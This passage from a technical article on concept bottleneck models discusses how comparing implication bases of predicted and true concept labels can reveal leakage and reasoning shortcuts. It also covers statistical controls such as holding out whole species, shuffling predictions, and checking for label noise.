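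However, predictions can be more regular than the true labels even without leakage. Park gives the example of photographs in which three of four people with earrings wear a necklace, compared with one of four without earrings. If a scarf hides the neck of someone wearing earrings, a model that makes the best use of the visible evidence should give "necklace" a probability of 75%. A threshold of 0.5 turns every such prediction into a yes. In a set of photographs with hidden necks, "earrings → necklace" would therefore hold in the predictions but fail in the true labels.

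*Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) proposes using such relationships to correct errors, for instance when two concepts exclude each other. A predicted-only rule can come from leakage, an ordinary mistake, or a real correlation that the threshold has exaggerated.

The comparison also does not depend on which row belongs to which input. If a model gave the eagle's concepts to the bat and the bat's to the eagle, the table would contain the same rows in a different order. The two bases would be identical, even though the model would be wrong about both animals. The method therefore needs a separate check of concept accuracy.

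### Reasoning shortcuts

A model takes a reasoning shortcut when it gets its answers right but its concepts mean something other than their names. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study this in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, using pairs of handwritten digits. The concepts are the two digits, and the task is to say whether their sum is odd. A model that reads every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 gets every answer right.

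Without any concept labels, all six models tested on this task predicted the answer well, with F1 scores of at least 0.90, but none scored above 0.49 on the concepts. Even the model given the correct rule for computing the answer scored only 0.43. When the task was to give the sum itself, which rules out this kind of shortcut, the same model scored 0.99 on the concepts.

Comparing bases would expose the shortcut with 0 and 1. Suppose a table has one column for each digit from 0 to 9 and one row for each image of a single digit. The basis for the true labels has 45 rules, one for each pair of digits, which state that no image shows both. The basis for the predictions has nine. Eight of them state that the digits 2 to 9 never occur, and in the true table every image of one of those digits breaks the rule for that digit. The ninth states that no image is both a 0 and a 1.

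Comparing implication bases would not detect a model that reads every 2 as a 4 and every 4 as a 2. Both digits are even, so the answers stay correct, and the 45 rules are the same in both tables. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that such an assignment is logically indistinguishable from the right one if the model learns only from the answers. It proposes providing one labeled image of each digit as a remedy.

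Another experiment by Bortolotti and colleagues shows how a gap in the data can hide a shortcut. They trained a bottleneck on every combination of odd and even digits except an even digit followed by an odd one. In those data, an even first digit always means an even sum, so the rule "first digit even → sum even" holds for the correct answers. The model's answers would obey it too, apart from a few errors.

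The model got almost every answer wrong on the combination left out of training, with an F1 of 0.01. It must have called nearly all of these sums even. In a comparison that included these pairs, the rule would almost always hold in the model's answers but fail in the correct ones. Giving the model all the concept labels raised the F1 only to 0.40, so a table of concepts without the answers could show no problem while the output stage still followed the false rule.

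### Controls for a real test

A predicted-only rule should still hold in the predictions for new inputs, and the true labels for those inputs should still violate it. The new inputs must differ enough from the original ones to test this. In CUB, all photographs of a species share one set of labels, which *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) traces to a majority vote, so the 11,788 photographs have at most 200 different rows of true labels. More photographs of the same species would add no new label combinations to the true table, so the test should hold out whole species.

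The same problem affects minimum support. CUB has about 59 photographs per species, so a rule with 59 supporting photographs may rest on only one species. Counting species would be better. It would also be better to require a minimum number of counterexamples in the true table, as well as a minimum number of cases that fit the premise, because otherwise one wrong label could make a rule look like leakage.

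Wrong labels are common enough to matter. In CelebA, a widely used collection of about 200,000 face photographs, Wu and colleagues found 235 images labeled as having both a mustache and no beard. When they cleaned the data, they changed at least one label on about 32% of the images. Each table used in the comparison therefore needs its own check before anyone treats it as correct.

To find out how many predicted-only rules would arise by chance, one can shuffle each concept's predictions among inputs with the same true value. This keeps the number of false positives and false negatives the same but breaks any link between the errors and other concepts. In the animal table, the false "flies" could fall on the penguin, the otter or the platypus. It creates "feathers → flies" on the penguin, "fur, eggs → flies" on the platypus, and no new rule on the otter. A random error would produce a predicted-only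 rule two times out of three, so the rule in the penguin example is no evidence of leakage on its own.

With more animals, the same pattern could be strong evidence. Suppose the model marked all 20 penguins as flying and none of 40 flightless mammals. If 20 errors fell at random among these 60 animals, the chance of this pattern would be about one in four quadrillion.

Shuffling can rule out luck, but a model might also mistake penguins for flying birds because they look like birds. To separate this kind of error from leakage caused by the task, one could train a second concept predictor with the same design on the concept labels alone. If "feathers → flies" appears in both sets of predictions, the likely cause is the images or the labels. If it appears only when the model also trains on the task, and does so across repeated runs, the task has probably shaped the concept.
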